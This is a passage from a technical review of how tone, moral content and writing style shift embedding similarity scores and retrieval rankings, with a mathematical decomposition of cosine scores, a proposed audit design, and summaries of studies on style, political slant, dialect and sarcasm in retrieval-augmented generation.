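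(0.80 − 0.82 × 0.68) / √((1 − 0.82²)(1 − 0.68²)) ≈ 0.58

The two scores thus share a good deal that has nothing to do with how moral people consider the actions.

The economic results also suggest that when a direction fails to measure its intended property, it may tend to measure general good and bad instead. The grammatical direction in both models and the economic direction in Gemini had strong moral links, and none of the three followed the property it was supposed to measure. OpenAI's economic direction followed price slightly and had no clear moral link. These four cases fit the explanation but are too few to establish a pattern. The wording may also have contributed, because the moral and economic lists both contrast "high" value with "low" value.

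Cho and colleagues also compared the moral and grammatical directions with one for physical movement in OpenAI's model. The correlation was only 0.04 in each case, so the overlap does not extend to every pair of directions. But because movement involves neither praise nor blame, a direction for another evaluative quality, such as delicious versus disgusting food, would have been a stronger test. An overlap with that direction would suggest that the directions reflect praise and blame in general.

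### Evidence that the embeddings may be at fault

Sentence embeddings can also have a strong good-or-bad component when nobody supplies a list of praise words. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested text-embedding-ada-002, an older OpenAI model, on picking the more pleasant of two situations. The single direction along which the embeddings varied most gave the right answer 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version of BERT trained on the full dataset reached 74.6%.

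The situations in that test differ mainly in how pleasant they are, so pleasantness would be expected to stand out. Still, the result makes it plausible that the sentence vectors in MoralGrammar68 also contain a large evaluative component, and that it would interfere with other measurements.

The researchers also studied open generative models, whose internal activity they could read. They built the grammatical direction in these models from sentences such as "I go to the store everyday" and "I goes to the store everyday". In one of the models, Qwen2.5 7B, scores on this direction changed with both grammatical errors and morality. Replacing the phrases with sentences therefore does not necessarily remove the effect.

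### Moral value or pleasantness

Even if the embeddings mix two kinds of value, the test cannot show that one of them is specifically moral. Cho and colleagues had the generative model Claude Opus 4.8 rate the sentences for both morality and valence (pleasantness), and the two ratings correlated at 1.00 in both sets. Every moral result in the table could therefore equally be about valence.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Value as Semantic Embedding* (2023), suggests that this matters for embeddings. Leshinskaya, who also worked on the later study, and Chakroff used an embedding based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to try to separate moral value from hedonic value, meaning what is good or bad for oneself. They could separate both kinds of value from an unrelated control property but not from each other. "Winning the lottery" received a high moral value and "losing my wallet" a low one, although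 neither is a moral act.

The later study contains careful controls for pleasantness and several other explanations, but the researchers ran all of them on generative models:

- For valence, they wrote sentences about morally neutral events, from a hot bath after a cold day to a dead rat behind a cupboard. They tested 11 models whose grammar ratings had followed morality. The link with valence was weaker than the link with morality in all 11, and statistically significant in only one. The results for price were mixed, with a significant link to valence in 8 of 19 models.
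- They also wrote sentences that pair good acts with unpleasant circumstances and bad acts with pleasant ones. This lowered the correlation between valence and morality in the grammar set to 0.57. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between morality and grammaticality ratings was still 0.30 after a statistical correction for valence.
- Immoral and ungrammatical sentences might both be rare in ordinary text. The researchers therefore measured perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. Correcting for it left a correlation of 0.49 between Qwen2.5 7B's morality and grammaticality ratings.
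- A direction built from luxury brands might track how familiar a brand is, so they replaced names with generic descriptions, such as "famous painting" for a Banksy. The link between moral and economic scores remained in all three models they tested.
- Errors might also change what a sentence describes. The 11 models repaired the damaged sentences, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged that at least 91% of each model's repairs kept the same people and actions.

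These controls are good evidence that some generative models are sensitive to moral content in particular. That evidence does not extend to the embeddings, because the embedding scores come from a different kind of model and a weaker method. The newer closed generative models from OpenAI and Google mostly kept grammar and morality separate in their ratings, while the two companies' embeddings did not, so findings from one kind of model do not reliably predict findings from the other. Running the valence sentences through the two embedding models would have been easy and would have addressed the most obvious gap.

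If either morality or pleasantness affected these scores, that would count as evaluative contamination, but the embedding results do not justify calling the contamination moral.

### Seventeen actions and two models

The 68 sentences contain much less moral variety than their number suggests, because they describe only 17 actions, each appearing four times. If the actions count as the sample, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.68 for OpenAI's model runs from about 0.30 to 0.87. An effect is likely, but its size is uncertain.

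The good and bad actions also differ in subject. The good ones involve rescue, adoption and clean water, while the bad ones involve theft, fraud and violence. The embedding of a sentence about a kidney donation reflects medicine and family as well as virtue, and any of these might lie closer to "well written". Pairs that differ in morality but share a subject, such as a shopkeeper who returns an overpayment and one who keeps it, would reduce this problem. The researchers used a pair like this in their valence controls but did not report embedding results for it.

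Comparing the four versions of each sentence could test grammar more fairly than the overall correlation does. The versions describe the same action, so a drop in the grammatical score from one to the next mostly reflects the errors. The overall correlation of 0.14 mixes these drops with much larger differences between actions, so it could be low even if the score responds slightly but consistently to errors. Subtracting each action's average score before calculating the correlation would reveal such a response.

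The choice of models also limits the study. The OpenAI model is still current, but it is less clear which Google model Cho and colleagues tested. They call it "embedding-001" in their text and "Gemini-emb-001" in their table. It is probably gemini-embedding-001, but Google also had an earlier model named embedding-001. The study did not test Google's newer gemini-embedding-2 or any open embedding models.

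### A test with sentence pairs

A better test would build the grammatical direction from pairs of sentences that differ only in their errors, as the researchers did for generative models. It would average the vectors of many correct sentences on neutral subjects, subtract the average for their incorrect versions, and check the resulting direction on new pairs. Only then would it score MoralGrammar68. The possible results have different explanations:

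| Does the direction detect errors in new sentences? | Do its scores follow morality in MoralGrammar68? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The phrases caused the original result |
| Yes | Yes | The embedding mixes grammar with moral or pleasant content |
| No | Yes or no | The embedding holds too little about grammar for this test to work |

If the embeddings contain too little information about grammar, researchers would need to test a property that embeddings represent well, such as the subject of a text or the size of an object. Such a property would also be closer to what people use embeddings for, since few systems rely on them to judge grammar. Running the same procedure on the valence sentences would show whether pleasantness alone can produce the effect. Testing several current models, such as gemini-embedding-2 and EmbeddingGemma 2, would show how general the effect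 is.

Even a clear positive result would not show whether the effect matters in a search, because the study did not measure retrieval and a correlation does not measure how much the scores change. Scores between −0.01 and 0.01 can correlate with morality as strongly as scores between −0.3 and 0.3. A shift of 0.01 would reorder only documents that were almost tied, while a shift of 0.3 could push a relevant document far down the list.

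## When tone is strong enough to change a ranking

Tone affects a search only if it changes the order of the documents. Whether it does depends on how much tone both the query and document vectors encode, and on how close the documents' scores would be without it.

### Splitting a score into tone and everything else

Let q and d be the vectors of a query and a document, both of length 1. Let v be a direction of length 1 that tracks tone, so that d·v is positive for pleasant text and negative for unpleasant text. Each vector is the sum of a part along v and a remainder at right angles to it:

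q = (q·v)v + q′

d = (d·v)v + d′

Multiplying these out gives four products. Two of them pair v with a remainder, and both are zero because v and the remainders are at right angles. Since v·v = 1, this leaves:

cos(q, d) = (q·v)(d·v) + q′·d′

The tone term, (q·v)(d·v), is positive when both texts lean the same way in tone and negative when they lean opposite ways. It is often small because it is the product of two numbers with magnitudes below 1. The other term, q′·d′, is the remainder score.

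The split is exact for any direction v, but it isolates tone only if v captures tone and nothing else. A direction built from complaints about hospitals and praise for restaurants would also separate medicine from food. Any tone that v misses stays in the remainder score.

### The condition for two documents to swap places

Suppose documents A and B have remainder scores r(A) and r(B). A ranks above B when:

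(q·v)(A·v − B·v) > r(B) − r(A)

If B matches the query better on everything except tone, A can still win, but only if its advantage in the tone term is larger than B's lead in the remainder score. Here is an invented example:

| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Position along the tone direction | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Remainder score | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Total for a pleasant query (q·v = 0.20) | 0.03 + 0.60 = 0.63 | −0.03 + 0.64 = 0.61 |
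| Total for a nearly neutral query (q·v = 0.05) | 0.0075 + 0.60 ≈ 0.61 | −0.0075 + 0.64 ≈ 0.63 |

The pleasant query puts A first, although B is closer on everything else. The nearly neutral query puts B first. The order changes at q·v = 0.04/0.30, or about 0.13. (The example keeps the remainder scores fixed. Strictly, a query with less tone has a longer remainder, which would raise both scores by about 2% here and leave the order the same.)

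### Which searches are exposed

Tone's effect on rankings depends on how widely documents vary along v, which a correlation does not measure. For a query with q·v = 0.20, tone can change the gap between two documents by at most 0.004 if their positions along v range from −0.01 to 0.01, and at most 0.12 if they range from −0.30 to 0.30.

Cho and colleagues found correlations of 0.80 and 0.68, which are compatible with either range. They do not report the range of their sentence scores, which would give one of the two factors in the product, but anyone with access to the two models could calculate it from the published sentences.

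If a query has no tone component (q·v = 0), the tone term is zero for every document, however angry. Strong tone can still lower a document's score, because its vector has a fixed length of 1 and a larger part along v leaves a shorter remainder, of length √(1 − (d·v)²). The remainder score falls by about 1% at d·v = 0.15 and by about 11% at 0.45, and an equally strong pleasant tone lowers it by the same amount. This is why the invented angry document scored 0.80 instead of 0.90 against a calm query.

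Tone is most likely to change the order of documents whose similarity scores are close, because even a small shift can reorder them. A small collection on varied subjects may have few such documents, while a patient forum with hundreds of posts about metformin and nausea may have many. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a paper on memory for language models, measures how closely retrieved documents resemble each other by their average cosine similarity. When this average is high, embedding similarity may fail to distinguish the documents, and the paper proposes switching to exact matching.

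In retrieval-augmented generation, the most important score gap is between the last passage included and the first one left out. If the system passes on five passages, and the fifth and sixth score 0.712 and 0.709, a shift of 0.004 can change which of them the generative model receives. The same shift between the top two passages would only change their order.

### Vectors that share a common direction

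The formula treats zero as neutral, but real embeddings are not centred on zero. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences in each of 38 models. The length of the average vector, μ, ranged from 0.19 to 0.86. For vectors of length 1, squaring this figure gives the expected cosine of two randomly chosen texts:

| Model | Length of μ | Expected cosine of two random texts |
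|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-m | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | 0.72 |

A cosine of 0.70 is therefore far above the average for the MiniLM model and slightly below it for the E5 model. This helps explain why Cao found that E5 models gave high scores even to pairs that people considered very dissimilar. The baseline can also change within one model. When Ren and colleagues put a classification instruction in front of each text, the length of the E5 model's average vector rose to 0.93, which raises the expected cosine to 0.86.

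To see whether the shared part can affect a ranking, write each vector as μ plus its own deviation, q = μ + q̃ and d = μ + d̃:

cos(q, d) = μ·μ + μ·q̃ + μ·d̃ + q̃·d̃

Within one search, μ·μ and μ·q̃ are the same for every document, so they shift every score by the same amount. But μ·d̃ differs between documents and does not depend on the query. If pleasant documents are slightly closer to the average direction than unpleasant ones, the pleasant documents gain a small advantage in every search, even when the query is calm.

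A neutrally worded query may still have a tone component, because μ·v need not be zero. If μ·v were 0.10, a typical neutral query would give a document with a tone component of +0.15 an advantage of 0.03 over one at −0.15. Ren and colleagues did not examine tone, so their results don't establish how large this effect is in real models. They found that removing the average direction changed mean benchmark scores by less than one percentage point in each of five models. The shared direction therefore seems to do little harm on average, although an average over hundreds of tasks could hide an effect on emotional text.

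### Uneven use of the vector space

Raw cosines are also hard to interpret when a few dimensions of the vectors dominate them. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a small number of "rogue dimensions" accounted for most of the cosine between word vectors in transformer language models.

GPT-2 is an extreme case. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) found that one of its 768 embedding dimensions held 41% of the variance and that two random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996. A cosine shift of only 0.002 is therefore half the gap between an average pair of sentences and two identical ones.

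Parupudi compared cosine with 18 other measures on 19 models, using seven datasets of labeled sentence pairs. In nine of the models, a single position accounted for more than 1% of the variance, and the best alternative to cosine improved the correlation with the labels by 0.055 on average. In the other ten, where the variance was spread more evenly, the improvement was only 0.001. Most of the models fine-tuned for embedding were in this second group, though E5-Mistral was not.

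*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) reports a wider advantage over cosine. Its measure divides the dot product of two vectors by the dot product they would have if the numbers in each were sorted by size. Across 11 embedding models, this measure agreed better than cosine with human similarity ratings. Parupudi did not test this measure, so the two results do not directly conflict. Neither study tested tone, and changing the formula would not remove tone from the vectors.

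Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*: they show mathematically that cosines from some linear models are arbitrary. For example, a recommendation system might predict a user's rating from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Doubling the first number in every item vector and halving the first number in every user vector leaves all the predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items.

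Contrastive training largely removes this freedom because the loss usually includes the cosine. But Steck and colleagues warn that regularisation, which constrains a model's weights during training, can have unintended effects on cosines in deep models too.

A shift of 0.01 therefore has meaning only in comparison with the shifts that other changes to the text produce in the same model.

### An audit with matched wording

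Anyone with access to an embedding model and a document collection can make that comparison. For the query "metformin side effects first weeks", a test set could contain these versions of one document:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Neutral | As my new nurse explained, metformin often causes nausea in the first weeks of treatment. |
| Neutral paraphrase | As my regular nurse explained, metformin often causes nausea in the first weeks of treatment. |
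| Negative | As my dreadful nurse explained, metformin often causes nausea in the first weeks of treatment. |
| Positive | As my wonderful nurse explained, metformin often causes nausea in the first weeks of treatment. |
| Topic change | As my new nurse explained, sertraline often causes nausea in the first weeks of treatment. |

Each version differs from the neutral one by a single word. The four metformin versions are the same length, state the fact in the same place and share the same words with the query. The last version is about an antidepressant, so it is a wrong answer and should score clearly lower.

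These controls are needed because retrievers respond to all three features. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) found that dense retrievers prefer short documents, facts near the beginning, repeated names and exact matches with the query's words. When a document without the answer combined these features, the retrievers chose the one with the answer less than 10% of the time. An angry remark placed before the fact would therefore put a document at a disadvantage regardless of tone, because it makes the document longer and moves the fact further from the beginning.

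The paraphrase shows how much the score moves when the wording changes but the tone and meaning don't. This effect can be considerable. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026), rewriting queries with a language model lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by 9.0% on a set of financial questions and raised it by 5.1% on a COVID-19 collection. An auditor who compared only original and angry texts might attribute such changes to anger.

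The audit then has five steps:

1. Write matched versions for about 250 queries, the number that Fayyaz and colleagues used for each comparison. Use several different words for each tone, because "dreadful" is also rarer than "new". Ask people to confirm that the versions state the same fact and differ in tone.
2. Calculate the score shift for each query, which is the score of the changed version minus the score of the neutral one. Report the average and the spread for each type of change.
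3. Put one version at a time into the real collection and record its rank. If all the versions were present together, they would push each other down.
4. Calculate recall at k, the share of relevant documents that appear in the top k results, for each version. With one relevant document per query, this is the share of queries for which that document makes the top k. Use the k of the actual system.
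5. Repeat the test with angry and grateful queries.

*Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) uses the same kind of score shift to study negation. It groups the pairs by how much of the text changed, from less than 2% of the characters to more than 25%, and notes that the raw shifts are comparable only within one retriever. Grouping by edit size would also suit a tone audit, since changing one hostile adjective is a mild test. Longer angry and grateful passages would provide a stronger test, provided each is paired with a neutral passage that has the same length and the same query words.

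The auditor can compare models by dividing the tone shift by the topic shift. Suppose paraphrases move the score by 0.004 on average in either direction, negative wording lowers it by 0.012, and a change of drug lowers it by 0.080. Negative wording then has three times the effect of ordinary rewording and 15% of the effect of changing the drug.

A statistically significant shift in scores can be too small to affect rankings. Fayyaz and colleagues use a paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error. With 250 queries, an average shift of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.01, t is about 3.2, which is clearly significant, but a shift of that size may leave nearly every ranking unchanged.

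Recall shows whether the shift matters in practice, but its net change combines losses and gains. If the neutral version reaches the top five for 200 of 250 queries and the angry version for 190, recall at 5 falls from 80% to 76%. The angry wording may have pushed 10 documents out of the top five and brought none in, or pushed 30 out and brought 20 in. The auditor should report both the number pushed out and the number brought in.

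Changing the tone of the query helps identify the cause. If angry documents fall in the ranking under calm or grateful queries but rise under angry ones, the model is matching the document's tone to the query's, as the product (q·v)(d·v) predicts. If they fall by about the same amount whatever the query, the cause is more likely a fixed disadvantage, such as one from μ·d̃ or from patterns in the training labels.

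No published study seems to have run such an audit for tone alone. The closest is *Writing Style Matters* (2024), in which GPT-4o rewrote Wikipedia passages in nine styles, including an emotive one, and ten retrieval models ranked the versions. Most of the models ranked the informal and emotive versions low. But the emotive versions were also longer than the originals, shared fewer words with them, and contained metaphors and stories. The study reports average ranks among ten versions of the same passage, not recall at k in a full collection, so it does not show how often an emotional document would drop out of a user's results.

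## Retrieval that favours or avoids emotional text

*Writing Style Matters* provides most of the evidence that retrievers respond to tone when the facts stay the same. Only three of its nine rewriting styles were emotional, and all three were cheerful or warm.

### Nine ways to rewrite a passage

The study used Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google and the Wikipedia passages that answer them. GPT-4o received these instructions for the nine styles:

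| Main change | Instructions to GPT-4o | Length compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| None specified | Simply rewrite the text | Similar |
| Simplicity | Clear, with simple language | Similar |
| Formality | Formal and concise; informal with emojis and slang; polite and traditional | Similar |
| Formality | Formal, detailed and technical | Longer |
| Emotion | Energetic and positive; friendly and empathetic with personal anecdotes; passionate with metaphors and storytelling | Longer |

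The friendly style was also casual, so it changed formality as well as emotion. None of the styles was angry, frightened or sad, so the results do not directly cover complaints or posts by worried patients. The study measured how many words each rewrite shared with the original, but it reports no human check that the rewrites kept the facts.

Most of the general-purpose embedding models ranked the original Wikipedia passages and the clear, simple rewrites near the top of the ten versions of each passage. If style had no effect, each version would have an average rank of about 5.5. The informal rewrite usually ranked lowest among those of similar length to the original, and the friendly and passionate rewrites ranked lowest among the longer ones.

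That last comparison is the most informative about emotion. The technical rewrite was also longer than the original, but it ranked above the friendly and passionate rewrites. Length alone therefore does not explain why those two ranked low, though vocabulary still might.

### How strong the preferences were

The study summarises each model's preferences in an "unfairness score":

score = (highest average rank − lowest average rank) × standard deviation of the average ranks

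The score is 0 if every style has the same average rank, and about 26 if a model puts the ten versions in the same order for every question. The table gives scores for seven of the ten systems, first with the original questions and then with questions that GPT-4o had rewritten:

| System | Original questions | Informal questions | Passionate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.10 | 0.53 | 9.30 |
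| LLM2Vec-Llama-2-7b | 1.35 | 3.46 | 11.79 |
| all-roberta-large-v1 | 7.37 | 3.20 | 1.14 |
| gte-large-en-v1.5 | 9.25 | 7.95 | 2.16 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 11.29 | 8.44 | 4.05 |
| SFR-Embedding-2_R | 16.14 | 16.34 | 7.21 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 19.29 | 16.28 | 16.04 |

A high score shows that a model ranks the styles unevenly, but not which styles it ranks lower. gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct scores high partly because it almost always ranks the original passage first. Retrieval models are often trained on Wikipedia passages, so it may favour the originals because they were in its training data rather than because of their style.

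SFR-Embedding-2_R and the E5 model ranked the clear, simple rewrites highest. The study suggests this is because they were the only embedding models tested that were fine-tuned on data written by language models. A version of LLM2Vec built on Mistral-7B, the same language model as SFR-Embedding-2_R, had a much lower unfairness score, which supports the view that training matters more than the underlying language model. Valentini and colleagues suggest that embedding models may learn style preferences like these partly from relevance labels.

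### Questions with a tone of their own

When the question was informal, technical or friendly, most models ranked the version of the passage in the same style highest. The exceptions were SFR-Embedding-2_R and the E5 model, which still ranked the simple version highest, and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, which still ranked the original highest.

Some models applied a fixed penalty to emotive documents, while others rewarded documents that matched the question's style. A tone audit would look for both patterns, which can also occur together. With passionate questions, the scores of all-roberta-large-v1 and gte-large-en-v1.5 fell close to zero, as they would if a reward for matching roughly cancelled a penalty on emotive text.

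LLM2Vec-Llama-2-7b showed the opposite pattern, with almost no preference among styles when the questions were plain but a strong one when they were passionate. BM25's score rose nearly as much, although BM25 compares words and has no representation of tone. A passionate question is longer and probably shares more words with a passionate passage. Vocabulary can therefore produce large differences between styles without any sensitivity to emotion, and it may also explain some of the apparent matching in the embedding models.

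### What each pattern would do to a distressed user's search

In this invented example, a frightened patient asks a health chatbot whether it is normal to keep vomiting after starting metformin. The chatbot ranks four documents and passes the top two to its generative model. A fixed penalty subtracts 0.04 from the score of every document with a frightened tone, while tone matching adds 0.03 to the score of such a document if the question also has a frightened tone.

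| Document | Content only | With fixed penalty | With matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened post whose author adds that the sickness stopped after two weeks | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Calm leaflet that lists sickness as a common early side effect | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Frightened post that asks the same question and has no answer | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Calm page about metformin doses | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

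Ranking by content alone would give the model the useful post and the leaflet. The fixed penalty would replace the post with a page about doses. Matching would keep the post but replace the leaflet with someone else's unanswered question.

The penalty on emotional text would do the most harm where useful information exists mainly in emotional writing, such as patients' accounts of what helped them. Matching tone would give someone whose query sounds frightened more frightened-sounding text than someone who asks the same question calmly, when a plain leaflet might be more useful to the frightened person.

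The study tested only positive emotional styles, so it is unknown whether either pattern occurs with fear. A model that ranks cheerful anecdotes low might also rank frightened posts low, or it might be responding only to the anecdotal form.

### Emoticons as a contrast

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *EmoRAG* that emoticons (faces typed with ordinary characters) can dominate retrieval. A query containing an emoticon tends to retrieve texts with the same emoticon, even if they are unrelated to the question.

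An emoticon attracts only identical emoticons, whereas a model responding to emotion should also match a smiling face with other smiling faces. Zhou and colleagues attribute the effect to the symbols' rarity in training text, which leads models to represent them poorly. Their result is therefore evidence that retrievers match rare symbols, and it provides little information about the effect of valence.

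The same mechanism might have contributed to one result in *Writing Style Matters*. The informal style included emojis, so an informal question and passage may sometimes have matched because they contained the same emoji.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the rewriting experiment on the embedding models of 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark for writing style with 96 datasets, more than half of them about the styles of individual authors. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the top five models on the general benchmark MTEB, scored 34.7 overall. The older all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 40.3, and the best model designed for style scored 50.8.

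Most of these tasks test whether a model can tell authors apart. A model that fails at this might represent style weakly and so be less affected by it when ranking documents, but it could still rank emotional passages low.

Qwen3-Embedding-8B is certainly not blind to how people write. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, trained linear classifiers on query embeddings from four open models, including this one. The classifiers could tell whether a health question contained features of African American Language with an average F1 score of about 99%. They could tell left-leaning from right-leaning political questions at about 85%. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true cases found.)

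### Political slant

Political slant is the tendency of a text to favour the left or the right. It is distinct from valence, since a calm article can be strongly partisan and an angry one can have nothing to do with politics. Research on slant is still useful here because it also examines how retrieved documents match the framing of a question.

Tang and colleagues had a language model write 3,723 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair concerned the same news story and the same aspect of it, such as fairness or economic effects, but one leaned left and the other right. Six retrievers searched about 17,000 articles, with left- and right-leaning coverage of each story in equal numbers. For each question the researchers calculated:

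lean = (right-leaning articles in the top 10 − left-leaning articles in the top 10) / 10

With every retriever, the right-leaning question in a pair retrieved a slightly more right-leaning set of articles. The average gap was 0.023 to 0.027 for the four open embedding models, 0.045 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 0.043 for BM25. Swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one changes the lean by 0.2, so the gap for OpenAI's model equals about one such swap in every four or five pairs. When the researchers corrected for partisan vocabulary, the gap for OpenAI's model fell to 0.029, close to those of the open models.

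Some of this may be correct retrieval. In one pair about the minimum wage, the left-leaning question mentions lifting people out of poverty and the right-leaning one mentions lost jobs. Articles about lost jobs are better results for the second question, whatever the politics of the person asking. The two questions differ in content, which an experiment on tone has to avoid.

Retrievers also favoured the questioner's side when Tang and colleagues used real questions from Reddit. With these questions, however, two of the five embedding models showed no clear gap after the correction for vocabulary.

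The problem predates current embedding models. *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?* (2020) describes an attempt to separate what a word refers to from its political connotations. With ordinary word vectors, 57% of the documents returned for right-leaning queries came from right-leaning news sources. With vectors intended to keep only the reference, the results were almost balanced.

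Commercial search engines can behave differently. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) compared Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, and reports that right-leaning queries returned more left-leaning sources than other queries did. These engines use many signals besides text similarity, so this result doesn't contradict the findings about embeddings. For the same reason, a bias in an embedding model won't necessarily appear in the final results of a larger system.

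There is also evidence that slant in retrieval affects the generated answer. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025) describes retrieval systems built from embedding models with different amounts of political or gender bias. The bias of the generated answers increased roughly in proportion to the bias of the embedding model. The generative models were less sensitive to political bias than to gender bias. Neutral answers usually required an embedding model biased in the opposite direction, not a neutral one.

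### Dialect in health questions

A second experiment by Tang and colleagues is closer to a tone audit because it changed the wording of questions while aiming to keep their content. They used software to add grammar and spelling features of African American Language to 4,999 patients' questions written in mainstream English. Each retriever then had to find the doctor's original reply to each question among 112,165 replies.

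The researchers scored each search as 1 divided by the rank of the correct reply, so a reply in fourth place scores 0.25. The dialect versions lowered the average score by 0.023 to 0.051, depending on the retriever. This probably overstates the effect of dialect, because the software introduced errors of its own. Real questions with these features also scored lower on every retriever. However, the difference was not statistically clear for one retriever, and the patients were asking about different problems.

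The experiment shows that differences in wording that should not matter can lower the rank of the right answer to a health question. Translating the dialect questions into mainstream English before the search did not close the gap. The experiment tested dialect rather than emotion, though, and fear in a question may affect the ranking quite differently.

### From retrieval to wrong answers

The clearest measurements of how wording affects answers concern informality, politeness, reading difficulty and errors. For *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to make questions less formal, more polite or harder to read. For example, a plain question about the author of *Dolores Claiborne* became a chatty one that began with "Hey" and ended by saying that the person asking was curious. They made other versions by adding typing errors or translating the questions into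 Afrikaans and back.

Informal wording reduced recall most on MS MARCO. Recall at 5 fell by 40.41% with the Contriever retriever, from about 0.25 to 0.15, and by 15.55% with the newer ModernBERT Embed. Politeness had the smallest effect, with an average drop of 6.48% across both retrievers and four question collections. Typing errors lowered recall by 18.51%.

The losses carried over to the generated answers. With ModernBERT Embed handling retrieval, informal questions reduced the share of responses containing the correct answer by an average of 7% to 19% across nine generative models, depending on the collection. Polite questions reduced it by 4% to 10%.

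The researchers also had the generative models answer without retrieval. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and things, all the types of rewriting together lowered performance by 22.53% with retrieval and 10.78% without it. Informal wording alone made almost no difference without retrieval, so most of the harm from informality seems to come from the documents that the retriever supplies.

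Two details make the size of this harm uncertain. The main measure checks whether the response contains the exact text of the correct answer, so it can mark a correct answer as wrong if it is worded differently. For the largest Qwen model on MS MARCO, informal questions lowered the score by 20.72% on this measure, but by only 4.05% when GPT-5-mini judged the answers. On the other hand, Cao and colleagues discarded rewritten questions whose embeddings were too different from the original's. This helped keep the meaning the same, but it may also have removed the rewrites that would have disturbed retrieval most.

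On PopQA with ModernBERT Embed, reranking improved retrieval by 16.56% for rewritten questions and 7.40% for the originals, but the rewritten questions still did worse. This fits another finding from the same study, that typing errors caused smaller losses in the top 100 results than in the top five. Many of the relevant passages had moved down the list but were still high enough for a reranker to move them back up.

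The study shows that changes in style can lead to worse retrieval and worse answers. None of the rewrites expressed fear, anger or grief, so it remains an inference that an emotional question would have the same effect.

### When the passages themselves are emotional

Tone could also cause problems after retrieval, when a generative model reads the passages. In *Emotional RAG LLMs*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024) had language models rewrite retrieved Wikipedia passages in 11 tones, including anger, fear and sadness. They tested question answering only on the sarcastic versions, some of which also contained deliberate factual errors.

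| Model | Neutral passages | Sarcastic passages, same facts | Passages mixed with sarcastic false ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.6% | 45.4% | 41.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.9% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| Mistral 8B | 46.3% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| Mistral Large | 46.4% | 47.0% | 43.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed when sarcasm was the only difference, except that Llama 2 70B lost two points. False information reduced accuracy much more. Because the researchers rewrote the passages after retrieving them, the middle column measures the effect on reading, not retrieval. They also added the sarcastic passages to the searchable collection, but those passages contained false facts, so that test cannot separate the effect of tone from the effect of error.

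In a related paper, *Reading with Intent* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025), a model rewrote the accurate sarcastic passages in a neutral tone before another model read them. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points across four models, from 0.2 points for Qwen2 72B to 5.9 for Llama 2 70B. Some of the gain may not have come from removing sarcasm, because in the earlier paper the same treatment raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 47.6% to 50.7% on passages that were already neutral.

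These models are old, and newer ones may handle sarcasm better. Still, the results suggest that retrieval is the weaker step, since a model can usually extract a fact from a sarcastic passage once it has the passage.

### The tone of the reply

Kang and McCosker (2026) argue in *TA-RAG* that retrieved documents influence the style of a reply so strongly that an instruction to be empathetic may have little effect. In one of their examples, a distressed person asks for help, and the system retrieves a clinical guideline and gives a correct but emotionally detached reply. In another, a peer-support service for people with HIV repeats the phrase "HIV patient" from a medical source, although its users prefer "person living with HIV".

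The usual tests of a RAG system would miss both problems because they check whether the reply is relevant and faithful to the sources. Kang and McCosker propose detecting signs of distress in the question, adding instructions about tone to the retrieved passages, and checking the finished reply. Their paper reports no experiments, so the harm it describes is also inferred.

If they are right, a retriever with a fixed preference for encyclopedic prose would make a detached reply more likely. A retriever that matches tone would give the generative model passages that express fear when the question does, and the reply might then sound alarmed.

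Studies of mental-health support have not yet settled whether retrieval favours or avoids emotional text. *When Retrieval Helps* (Oh, Kim and Choi, 2026) compared answering mental-health support questions without retrieval, with retrieval every time, and with retrieval only when a draft answer seemed to need it. Retrieval did not always help. The study did not compare calm and distressed versions of the same question, so it does not show whether distress affected what the system retrieved.

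Measuring the effect on answers would also require some care with embeddings. Kang and McCosker suggest using embedding similarity, among other measures, to check that a reply keeps its meaning when a system makes it more sympathetic. But in *Writing Style Matters*, most embedding models rated FlanT5's very short answers as more similar to a reference answer than the fuller ones from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, even though human judges had marked all of these answers as correct. Adding a sentence of sympathy to a reply could likewise lower its similarity score even if the reply keeps all its facts.

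## Retrieval that cannot tell support from opposition

When someone searches for arguments against closing a bridge to cars, a dense retriever may return arguments for the closure, because they cover the same subject in the same words. This is polarity insensitivity, the opposite of evaluative contamination, because the similarity score hardly changes when the claim is reversed.

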